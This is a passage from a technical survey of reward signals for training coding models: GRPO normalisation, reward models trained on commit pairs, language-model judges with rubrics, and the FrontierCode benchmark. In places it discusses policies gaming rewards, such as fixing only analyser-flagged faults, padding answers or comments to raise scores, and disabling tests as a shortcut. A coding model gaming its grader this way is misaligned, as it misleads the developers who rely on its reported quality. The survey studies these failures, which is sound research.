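The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which covers many tasks, so that groups with tiny score differences get small advantages relative to other groups. The table compares the three rules on a group with two passing and two failing rollouts and on the judge's scores above, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.4.

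| Rule | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 | Scores 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Do not divide | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | +1.25, +1.25, −1.25, −1.25 | −0.025, 0, 0, +0.025 |

There is some evidence that leaving out the division helps when scores are noisy. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests, using scores from a reward model. Without the division, its win rate rose from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on one benchmark and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark. The change made little difference on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward, as expected from their account of noise.

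*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) defends the division, noting that it evens out the size of updates and makes training steadier, and proposes correcting for noise within the update. Liu and colleagues removed the division on a task with two rule-based rewards, one for calling the right software tool and one for using the right format. The policy learned to call the right tool as well as before but failed to learn the format reliably. Neither reward was noisy, so the two results are compatible. A trainer has less reason to drop the division with a reliable grader than with an inconsistent judge.

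A third method, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes all three methods as different treatments of the same standard deviation. DAPO's filter suits pass-or-fail rewards, but when a judge returns decimals, four scores are seldom exactly equal, so groups that differ only by noise stay in training. A trainer could instead discard groups whose spread is smaller than the judge's usual inconsistency, which is easy to measure by scoring the same code several times.

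Liu and colleagues' method, also called GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward, multiplies each by its weight, adds them up and then rescales the result across the batch. It is meant to preserve information that is lost when the rewards are summed first. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout scores higher on both rewards or on only one, while GDPO gives it a larger advantage when it scores higher on both. *AesCode* (2026), a system for generating code from a prompt and a reference image, uses GDPO to combine seven rewards.

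GDPO still normalizes quality scores within each group, so a noisy difference of 0.02 can count as much as a large one, even in groups where some rollouts fail. But it applies the quality weight after normalizing, so the weight no longer cancels out. With a weight of 0.1, the judge's four scores contribute advantages of at most 0.14 before the final rescaling, instead of 1.41. The trainer can therefore again control how much the quality grader influences the policy, but noise makes up as much of that influence as before.

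### Fewer warnings, similar ratings

Kadam provides the most direct test of whether a policy trained on analyser findings writes code that is better by other measures, combining a review of 628 studies with new experiments. Of the 124 reviewed studies that changed a model's training, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the training was meant to improve.

Kadam fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no analyser findings. Kadam compared this with best-of-n, which samples several answers from a model without further training and keeps the one chosen by a ranker. Kadam's ranker removed answers that failed the public tests, then chose the one with the fewest findings, weighted by severity. The trained and untrained models both generated four answers per task and used the same ranker, so any difference between them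 comes from the training.

| Measure | Single answer | Best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B: issues per thousand lines | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B: cognitive complexity | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B: judge's score, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B: issues per thousand lines | 28.89 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B: cognitive complexity | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
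| Gemma 4 26B: judge's score, 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

Training removed a further 6.30 and 6.69 issues per thousand lines, about a third of those left after best-of-n. The other measures changed little. The changes in complexity were within the margin of error, as was the 0.03 rise in the larger model's judge score. The smaller model's judge score rose by 0.17, which was outside the margin and may reflect a slight real improvement. Human ratings, pooled over both models, rose by 0.07 on the same five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

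This is more striking because analyser findings are generally a reasonable guide to quality. In a sample of 440 programs, those with fewer issues got much better ratings from Kadam, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Yet training that reduced the number of issues barely improved the ratings. The policy may have learned to fix only the faults that analysers report. Alternatively, best-of-n may have already captured most of the available improvement, since the judge's scores were close to the top of the scale. Results from another technique in the same experiments support the first explanation. Showing a model its analyser findings and asking for revisions cut issues even further than training did, but the judge rated the revised code lower than best-of-n code on all four models tested.

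The human ratings deserve some caution. Kadam, the paper's only author, was one of the two main raters. The other main rater and three people who rated a smaller sample were engineers at the same company. The two main raters did not know which technique had produced each program, though they might have recognised a style. Kadam also measured maintainability on all the programs, including incorrect ones, so a short program that didn't work could count as clean code.

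After training, the larger model solved 88.3 per cent of HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, compared with 96.1 per cent for a single answer from the untrained model. There was no such loss on programming contests held after July 2026, where the scores were 28.1 and 27.7 per cent, but a proportional loss there would be only about two points, well inside the margin of six. LiveCodeBench problems that postdate Gemma's training data are more informative. The trained model solved 79.8 per cent of these, compared with 69.9 per cent for a single untrained answer and 74.4 per cent for the best of four. Kadam suggests two reasons why HumanEval+ might be the exception: the models may have seen its problems before, or a model that already scores 96 per cent may have little room to improve.

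## Reward models trained on comparisons of code

Most developers who saw both versions of the parcel function would probably choose the one with the table of rates. A reward model learns from many such choices instead of following fixed rules, and it can then score code that nobody has compared.

### How a model learns from pairs

Each training example contains a task, a preferred piece of code and a rejected one. The reward model reads the task with one piece of code at a time and returns a number $s$. The usual training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

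$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If $A$ is the preferred code, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Let $A$ be the parcel function with the lookup table and $B$ the one with five branches. The table shows the loss for three possible pairs of scores. The last column, $1 - P$, is how strongly the update pushes $s_A$ up and $s_B$ down.

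| $s_A$ | $s_B$ | $P$ | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair in the wrong order changes the model a lot, and a pair that it already separates widely changes it very little.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that the code is good, and scores on different tasks need not be comparable. This suits GRPO, which only compares rollouts on the same task.

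The method can also represent disagreement among developers. If 69 per cent of them choose the table, the average loss is lowest when the table scores 0.8 higher than the alternative. But the model can learn this only if the data include the dissenting choices, and most datasets have only one label per pair.

### Mining preferences from commits

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduced the largest open collection of code preferences so far, with about 354,000 pairs in eight programming languages. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion for readability and maintainability. Paul and colleagues used the pairs to train Qwen3 language models into six reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

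Paying developers to compare that many programs would be expensive, so many of the pairs come from the history of GitHub projects. When a commit (a saved change) tidies a file, the new version can serve as the preferred code and the old version as the rejected one.

Paul and colleagues began with about 28 million single-file commits. To find the ones about readability, they searched for terms such as "dead code", "simplify" and "technical debt", then trained a small classifier on the results to find more. They kept commits from merged pull requests if nobody had reverted them and the project had at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues. Several language models then read each change and filtered out those with mixed or unclear aims. Commits rarely come with a request that a coding model could answer, so a language model also wrote a task description to fit both versions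 of the file.

This process produced 126,586 training pairs, just over a third of the collection. Most of the rest come from code-search data, programs with deliberately inserted bugs, security fixes and programming contests.

A hand-optimised loop might deserve a high score for speed and a low one for readability, so the reward model also needs a prompt, placed before the task and the code, that specifies which criterion to apply. The readability prompt mentions descriptive names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments where necessary. During training, 65 per cent of examples included one criterion, 20 per cent included all of them and 15 per cent included none.

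Stating the criterion in the prompt improves accuracy moderately. The 8-billion-parameter model ordered 86.1 per cent of readability pairs correctly when the prompt named only readability, and 82.5 per cent when it listed all five criteria. A version trained without criterion prompts ordered 82.1 per cent correctly. A version trained only on readability pairs reached just 71.1 per cent, so training on pairs for the other criteria seems to help too, though this version also had far fewer training examples.

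### Accuracy on readability and correctness

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of 8,866 pairs. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred code the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model gets right, for some of the strongest earlier models, one earlier model made for code, and three of the new models.

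| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 65.8 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| AceCodeRM-32B (made for code) | 73.7 | 46.4 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 87.6 |

The earlier models were much better at recognising correct code than readable code. Even the smallest Themis model beat all of them on readability.

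However, 1,371 of the 1,499 readability pairs came from the same kind of commit mining as the training data, although from later years and different projects. The other 128 came from NoFunEval, an older benchmark whose pairs are maintainability fixes confirmed by CodeQL, a static analyser. The 32-billion-parameter Themis model got 90.2 per cent of the mined pairs right but only 59.4 per cent of the NoFunEval pairs. Two earlier general-purpose models did at least as well on the NoFunEval pairs: WorldPM-72B also got 59.4 per cent right, and a model with only 1.8 billion parameters got 67.2 per cent.

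With 128 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8.5 points, so the ranking on NoFunEval is uncertain, but the fall from 90 per cent is much too large to be chance. CodeQL fixes may be hard to recognise, since most of the earlier models also scored close to 50 per cent on them. Or Themis may have partly learned what its pipeline selects, because similar search terms and language-model filters were used to choose both the training pairs and most of the test pairs. In either case, the 90 per cent figure is a poor estimate of Themis's accuracy on a policy's rollouts, which come from neither source.

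### What a merged commit shows

A merged commit is evidence that someone who knew the project thought the change was worth making and that the project accepted it, which is better evidence than a stranger's rating of an isolated function. But whoever approved the pull request may have wanted a new feature and barely looked at the tidying that came with it. Approval is also inconsistent, as METR found when maintainers reviewed patches that had already been merged.

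Developers wrote both versions in each pair, but language models judged which changes clearly improved readability, so the pairs reflect the models' judgments as well as the developers'. A change that a developer valued but the models did not classify as a clear improvement would probably have been excluded.

The newer version is always the preferred one, so a reward model could also learn to favor signs of newer code, such as recent language features, without learning much about readability. Each commit changes only one file, so the pairs contain little information about how well a project divides its work between files, which matters greatly for modularity.

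The commit also doesn't show whether later work became easier. One developer might replace the branches in the parcel function with a table, and another might restore them a year later because the pricing rules have changed. Both changes may be sensible, but they give the reward model opposite preferences. The model's input includes the file and a task description, but not the changes that the developers expected to make next.

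### Labels made by a judge

An earlier paper, *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), took its preferences from a language model. It collected 10,000 programming requests and four answers to each, drawn from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities, such as readability or coding style. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each request then formed a pair.

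These ratings depended heavily on comments, one of several surface features that can sway a judge. The readability instructions were mainly about comments and documentation. In one published example, the judge called the code clear but gave the answer 2 out of 5 because the comments were "minimal".

Weyssow and colleagues did not train a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the score becomes

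$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. Reducing the loss therefore makes the policy more likely to write the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one.

They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct in this way, sometimes after first training it to imitate answers written by GPT-4. Two judges then scored the results from 1 to 10, using GPT-4-Turbo's answers as a reference.

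| Version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Score from GPT-3.5-Turbo | Score from GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

Adding DPO after imitation raised the score by 1.25 points according to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had made the labels, but by only 0.01 according to GPT-4-Turbo. Imitating GPT-4 raised it by 0.37 points according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.12 according to GPT-4-Turbo. Each judge reported a larger gain from training on its own output or that of a closely related model. When the same model labels the training data and scores the result, a high score may show only that the policy has learned that model's preferences.

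GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings may, however, reflect a real improvement that GPT-4-Turbo's missed. Two members of the team rated a sample of answers themselves, and their readability ratings agreed more with GPT-3.5-Turbo's (0.83 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with GPT-4's (0.48 and 0.43). But the sample had only 20 answers for each quality, and ratings up to two points apart counted as agreement.

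### Why a good ranker can train badly

A reward model can be good at picking the best of several solutions and still fail as a training reward. The best demonstration is *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to judge correctness by predicting whether a patch resolves an issue, without running it. The model reads the full rollout and its final patch, then answers YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers. These models were trained on test results rather than comparisons, but a trainer would use their scores in the same way as those of a comparison-trained model.

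Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model, A and B. When used to select the best of several attempts, A raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A's rewards improved steadily, while training with B's became unstable and collapsed.

An invented group of four rollouts shows how this can happen:

| Rollout | Correct? | Score | GRPO advantage |
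|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 3 | No | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | No | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Best-of-n would keep the first rollout, which is correct, and the other scores would not matter. GRPO uses all four scores, so it makes the correct second rollout much less likely and the broken third one slightly more likely.

Discrimination is how well a grader separates correct from incorrect rollouts in general. The usual statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the example, the correct rollout scores higher in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Version A had an AUC of 0.764 and version B had 0.669.

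Calibration measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Of all the rollouts that score about 0.7, about 70 per cent should be correct. To measure the error, Shum and colleagues sorted $n$ rollouts into ten bins $B_1, \dots, B_{10}$ by score and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\big|$$

The expected calibration error was 0.077 for version A and 0.210 for version B. If solutions that score 0.9 are correct only 60 per cent of the time, the policy gets too much reward for writing them.

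A grader needs to distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones as well as be calibrated. If half of all rollouts are correct, a grader that scores every one 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no training signal for GRPO. Some calibration errors, such as halving every score, are harmless under GRPO because they leave the advantages unchanged. Errors do harm when they stretch some differences between scores more than others, or when the trainer adds the score to another reward.

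The experiment does not show which of the two properties caused the collapse. Versions A and B each learned from 20,000 examples, but A had two successful rollouts for every failure, while B had one for every four failures. A's examples also came from a wider range of models and tasks. The comparison does establish that best-of-n results are not enough to choose a reward model for training.

The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to 0.067 with 100,000. It kept falling beyond 25,000 examples, although best-of-n gained little from the extra data. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the success rate could fall as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool was more likely to include a bad patch with a very high score.

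For the main training runs, Shum and colleagues combined the finished reward model's score with the test result. A rollout that passed earned 1 plus the score, one that failed earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failing rollout could never earn more than a passing one. The policy trained this way resolved 54.8 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 per cent after training on tests alone. Training on the learned score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination.

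The same pattern held on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the combined reward reached 35.7 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for tests alone and 33.0 per cent for the learned score alone. A poorly calibrated model, trained on only 5,000 examples, reached 21.0 per cent.

A trainer could calibrate a maintainability score against developers' choices, since there is no test result to calibrate it against. If the score is well calibrated, developers should choose the higher-scoring code about 69 per cent of the time in pairs where the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 69 per cent chance of being chosen. The accuracy figures for Themis do not measure calibration, because a pair counts as right whenever the preferred code scores higher, whether by 0.01 or by 5.

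### No direct test in reinforcement learning

Kadam's review of research up to October 2026 found no well-documented study that used a multi-criteria code reward model in reinforcement learning and then checked maintainability with an independent measure. No later study appears to have done so.

Paul and colleagues tested Themis without using it to train a policy. They checked whether it could find correct solutions among 40 attempts at a contest problem, and whether it could tell correct from incorrect programs after changes designed to fool a grader. On the altered programs, the largest model was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time and the smallest 50 to 53 per cent, about the same as guessing. Both tests measured only correctness, so they do not show how easily a policy could inflate the readability score.

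Other recent verifiers for coding models also learn from tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the test result and −1 when it does not. *ExecuCritic* (2026) keeps training its critic on the coding model's latest output so that the critic can learn the model's current mistakes. A fixed reward model cannot adapt in this way. Themis learned only from commits made before March 2019, when people wrote nearly all the code on GitHub, and reinforcement learning would move the coding model's output further from those commits with each update.

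Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with DPO. As with GRPO, training reduced the number of analyser findings but hardly changed the human ratings, which were 0.02 points higher than for best-of-four, well within the margin of error. Kadam also cites research on general-purpose language models in which most of the improvement in a reward model's scores came from longer answers. A policy trained on a readability score could similarly raise its score by adding unnecessary comments.

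## Language-model judges that apply written rubrics

A reward model returns a score without reasons, so a trainer cannot tell whether a low score came from a misleading name, a missing comment or something unrelated to quality. With a rubric, someone first writes criteria for good code on the task. A language model then checks the code against each criterion, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward.

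### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average. A rubric for task $x$ has $k$ criteria, and criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$. The judge returns $c_j = 1$ if answer $y$ meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If the only criterion is that the code passes its tests, and a test script checks this instead of a judge, the formula gives the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

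Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are frequent or serious mistakes. They word each pitfall positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

The same weights can serve for code. Suppose the shop from the parcel example keeps the version with the table of rates, and a new task asks for an express service at twice the normal price. One rollout adds this:

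```python
EXPRESS_MULTIPLIER = 2

def express_cost(region, kilos):
    discount = shipping_cost(region, kilos)
    return discount * EXPRESS_MULTIPLIER
```

The patch also reformats `invoices.py`, a file that has nothing to do with delivery. It passes the tests, and a judge applies four maintainability criteria:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `shipping_cost` instead of copying its rates | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
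| Leaves files unrelated to delivery alone | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |
| Each name describes the value it holds | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Gives the express multiplier a name | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |

The reward is 1.3 / 2.9, or about 0.45. Renaming `discount` to `standard_cost` would raise it to 0.69, and leaving `invoices.py` alone as well would raise it to 1. A patch that copied the rates but met the other three criteria would earn 0.66, more than this one, even though it would fail the only essential criterion, reusing the function.

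These four criteria allow only 14 different scores, so rollouts will often tie. A single inconsistent verdict, even on the optional criterion, can break a tie, and GRPO then magnifies the difference in score.

The other option is to show the judge the whole checklist, with its categories, and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose numerical weights and lets the judge treat a one-line change to `invoices.py` as less serious than a hundred-line one. But the trainer gets only a single number without a breakdown, much as with a reward model.

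### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two versions on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts for each subject. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini to judge them.

The single overall score worked best. Compared with a baseline judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the rubric improved results by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this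 problem.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria. Every policy in the table was trained with GRPO, and the judge always gave one overall score.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
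| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model's rubrics were about as useful as the human-written ones, but only when it had a good answer to work from. For code, a project's merged patch could serve as that answer, although a rubric based on one patch may penalise good solutions that take a different approach.

Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise. The same is likely true of code. "Each name describes the value it holds" applies to any project, but only someone who has read the code that uses `shipping_cost` would know to write a criterion about it.

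### What the judge reads

The simplest judge reads only the task, the patch and the rubric. That is enough for the express-delivery patch because the first criterion names `shipping_cost`. If the criterion were only "reuses existing helpers", the judge would have to search the repository for them. A trainer can therefore search the repository once, when writing the rubric, or have the judge search it every time it grades a rollout.

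Some criteria need no judge. A short script can list the files a patch changed, and a linter (a static analyser that checks style) can report formatting errors. The judge can read this output along with the patch, or the trainer can count it as a separate criterion.

Giving a judge more information can make some of its verdicts worse. *The Verification Horizon* tested an agent that inspects training tasks and scored it by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. When the agent was given some examples and the original fix, its F1 rose from 75 to 81 on whether a task's tests matched its instructions, but fell from 94 to 91 on whether the instructions were clear. Perhaps unclear instructions seem clearer to a reader who has already seen the solution.

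In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) note that yes-or-no checklist verdicts are easy to add up but coarse, while written comments are more detailed but hard to turn into a number. A scale with a description of each level falls between the two. Shan and Shao also warn that a rubric's wording and layout can change the scores, so two trainers with the same standards could get different rewards.

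### Three designs for code

Researchers have built several judges of this kind for code, mostly to help models produce working software. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) describes a system from the training-data company Scale AI in which an agent explores the repository before writing the criteria. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026) describes a system from the phone maker vivo that scores the steps of a rollout as well as its result. The Qwen team's evaluator, from June 2026, inspects a whole generated codebase.

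| Design | What it mainly measures | What its scores are for |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Rubrics | Correctness, plus unnecessary edits | Selecting the best of several patches |
| SWE-TRACE | Progress towards a working fix, and efficiency | Reinforcement learning, and choosing actions at inference |
| Qwen codebase evaluator | Whether the codebase meets its specification | Filtering training data |

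Raghavendra and colleagues give the rubric-writing agent a description of the issue and let it search and read the repository. It then writes weighted criteria under four headings:

- whether the patch changes the right files and nothing more;
- whether it meets the requirements in the issue;
- whether it avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests;
- whether it will run without errors.

A separate judge marks each criterion as pass or fail without running any code, and the weighted total ranks the candidate patches.

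They tested this on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with 16 candidate patches for each. The patches they selected with the rubrics resolved 54.2 per cent of issues when Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote the candidates and 40.6 per cent when Qwen3-32B did. These rates were 4.0 and 3.5 percentage points higher than when they selected patches with a classifier that scores them directly.

Raghavendra and colleagues then had the same model write rubrics from the issue alone, without access to the repository. The success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches (about 20 of 500 issues) and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's (about 7). The smaller drop could be chance. The criteria changed more clearly. For one issue in the web framework Django, the agent with access named the file to edit, the interface to preserve and the special case to handle. Without access, it asked only that the patch "touch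 the right code path" and fix the behaviour, which leaves the judge to work out which path is right.

Writing these rubrics takes a strong model, but each task needs only one rubric, and a lightweight judge can then apply it almost as well as a frontier model. This would help reinforcement learning, which grades many rollouts of the same task. Stronger models also write longer rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes more than 20 criteria per rubric, while Qwen3-32B writes about 10. A longer rubric can distinguish a patch that meets 18 of 22 criteria from one that meets 15, while a rubric with five criteria might give both the same score.

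Raghavendra and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct patch got a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 88.6 per cent of the time. They also examined patches that passed the tests but got a low rubric score. In 54 per cent of these cases, the low score reflected a substantive problem, such as a fix that hid the symptom but left the underlying bug. That supports using rubrics alongside tests, but in the other 46 per cent a working patch lost points without a comparably good reason, and a policy trained on these scores would have learned from those mistakes too.

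Most of the substantive problems were bugs that better tests might have caught. The heading closest to maintainability is about changing the right files. Correct patches scored near the maximum for meeting the requirements and avoiding shortcuts, but sometimes lost points for unnecessary edits. Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores only to select patches and list reinforcement learning as future work.

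SWE-TRACE uses a rubric in reinforcement learning. A rollout on a repository task can take hundreds of steps, and a test result at the end does not show which steps helped. Han and colleagues therefore add a rubric agent that gives feedback on intermediate steps. When the trained model is in use, the same agent compares possible next actions and discards weak ones early, which takes less compute than finishing many rollouts and picking the best.

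They define a good step mostly by how quickly it leads to a fix. Before reinforcement learning, they built demonstrations by generating several actions at each step and keeping the one with the highest progress score. An action scored well if it improved the test results, moved towards the relevant functions, resembled the known fix or revealed useful debugging information. It lost points for using many tokens or repeating earlier work. They used the rejected actions as examples of bad steps to train the step scorer.

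None of these terms directly measures how readable the finished code is. A policy might lose points for reading a neighbouring file to learn the project's conventions, because that uses tokens and does not bring the tests closer to passing. Han and colleagues call their rubric feedback "design-aware", but the improvements they report are in issues resolved, tokens used and speed.

The Qwen evaluator is meant for large programs built from long specifications, where many designs could be valid and nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance. *The Verification Horizon* describes it as an agent that reads the finished codebase and checks it against the specification over several rounds, choosing what to look at as it goes. The team used its scores to choose training examples, and a model trained on those examples consistently did better than one trained on the same amount of randomly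 selected data. Random selection is a weak baseline, but the result suggests the scores contain useful information. Filtering also tests a judge less severely than reinforcement learning does, because the policy cannot keep adjusting its output to get a better score.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition (the company behind the coding agent Devin), comes closer to a rubric for maintainability, though it is not a training reward. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 of their own repositories, with grading criteria for what they would merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took more than 40 hours, so the full set took more than 6,000. At 40 hours each, rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would have taken 800,000 hours, so maintainers probably couldn't write criteria this way for a large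 training set.

The criteria for a task combine several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests, which a language model can adapt to different function names or error messages |
| The rest of the project still works and follows its style rules | The project's own build, test and lint commands |
| The agent wrote useful tests | The agent's new tests must fail on the original, broken code |
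| The patch stays within its task | Limits on which files and how many lines it changes, sometimes with a judge |
| The code is readable, well designed and consistent with the project | A judge reads the patch, and its score must reach a threshold |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop them from merging the patch, or a non-blocker. All the correctness checks are blockers. Readability, style and type safety are usually non-blockers. The score is

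$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} & \text{if the patch meets every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This works like a gate on test results, except that some blockers concern code quality. In one task, the model must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ project. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could detect the difference. But if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the first line of each warning will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

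Lu and colleagues also had the authors test their own criteria. Each author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that took a different approach, to see whether the rubric would unfairly reject it. Authors also had to write four solutions with scores spread between 0 and 100 per cent. Cognition claims a false-positive rate 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark built from real repositories, but this figure comes from the company's analysis of its own product.

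The latest version uses larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores from 27 October 2026, with each model at its best setting for reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1, % | Version 2.0, % | Drop, points |
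|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points and the others lost 19 or more. The tasks were harder and the standards were stricter, so the drop cannot be attributed to code quality alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the models also ran inside different agent programs, at least in version 1.1, so part of the difference between two models may come from those programs.

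The reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80 per cent of the version 2.0 tasks. Audits of the merged code often found subtle edge cases, and one found a security hole. A trainer who generates rubrics from merged patches would risk copying such faults into the criteria.

### The gap between passing and the full score

FrontierCode also has a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet every blocker. For Claude Sonnet 5, Cognition (2026) reported a pass rate of 57.6 per cent and a score of 53.8 per cent on the full set of 150 tasks in June 2026, under an earlier version of the benchmark. Since a solution that fails a blocker scores zero, the average score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing solutions. The passing solutions therefore averaged

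$$\frac{53.8}{57.6} \approx 0.93$$

Of the 46.2 points that Sonnet 5 missed, failed blockers account for 42.4 and the remaining criteria for only 3.8.

The 93 per cent average includes the weight of the blockers, all of which a passing solution meets by definition, so it does not measure readability alone. If non-blockers made up a fifth of the total weight, for example, the passing solutions would have earned only about two-thirds of that fifth. The pass rate is also lower than a pure correctness rate, because a working patch can fail a blocker like the one for `LOG_WARNING()`. The 3.8-point gap therefore understates how much quality affects the score.

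### What developers disclose about their rewards

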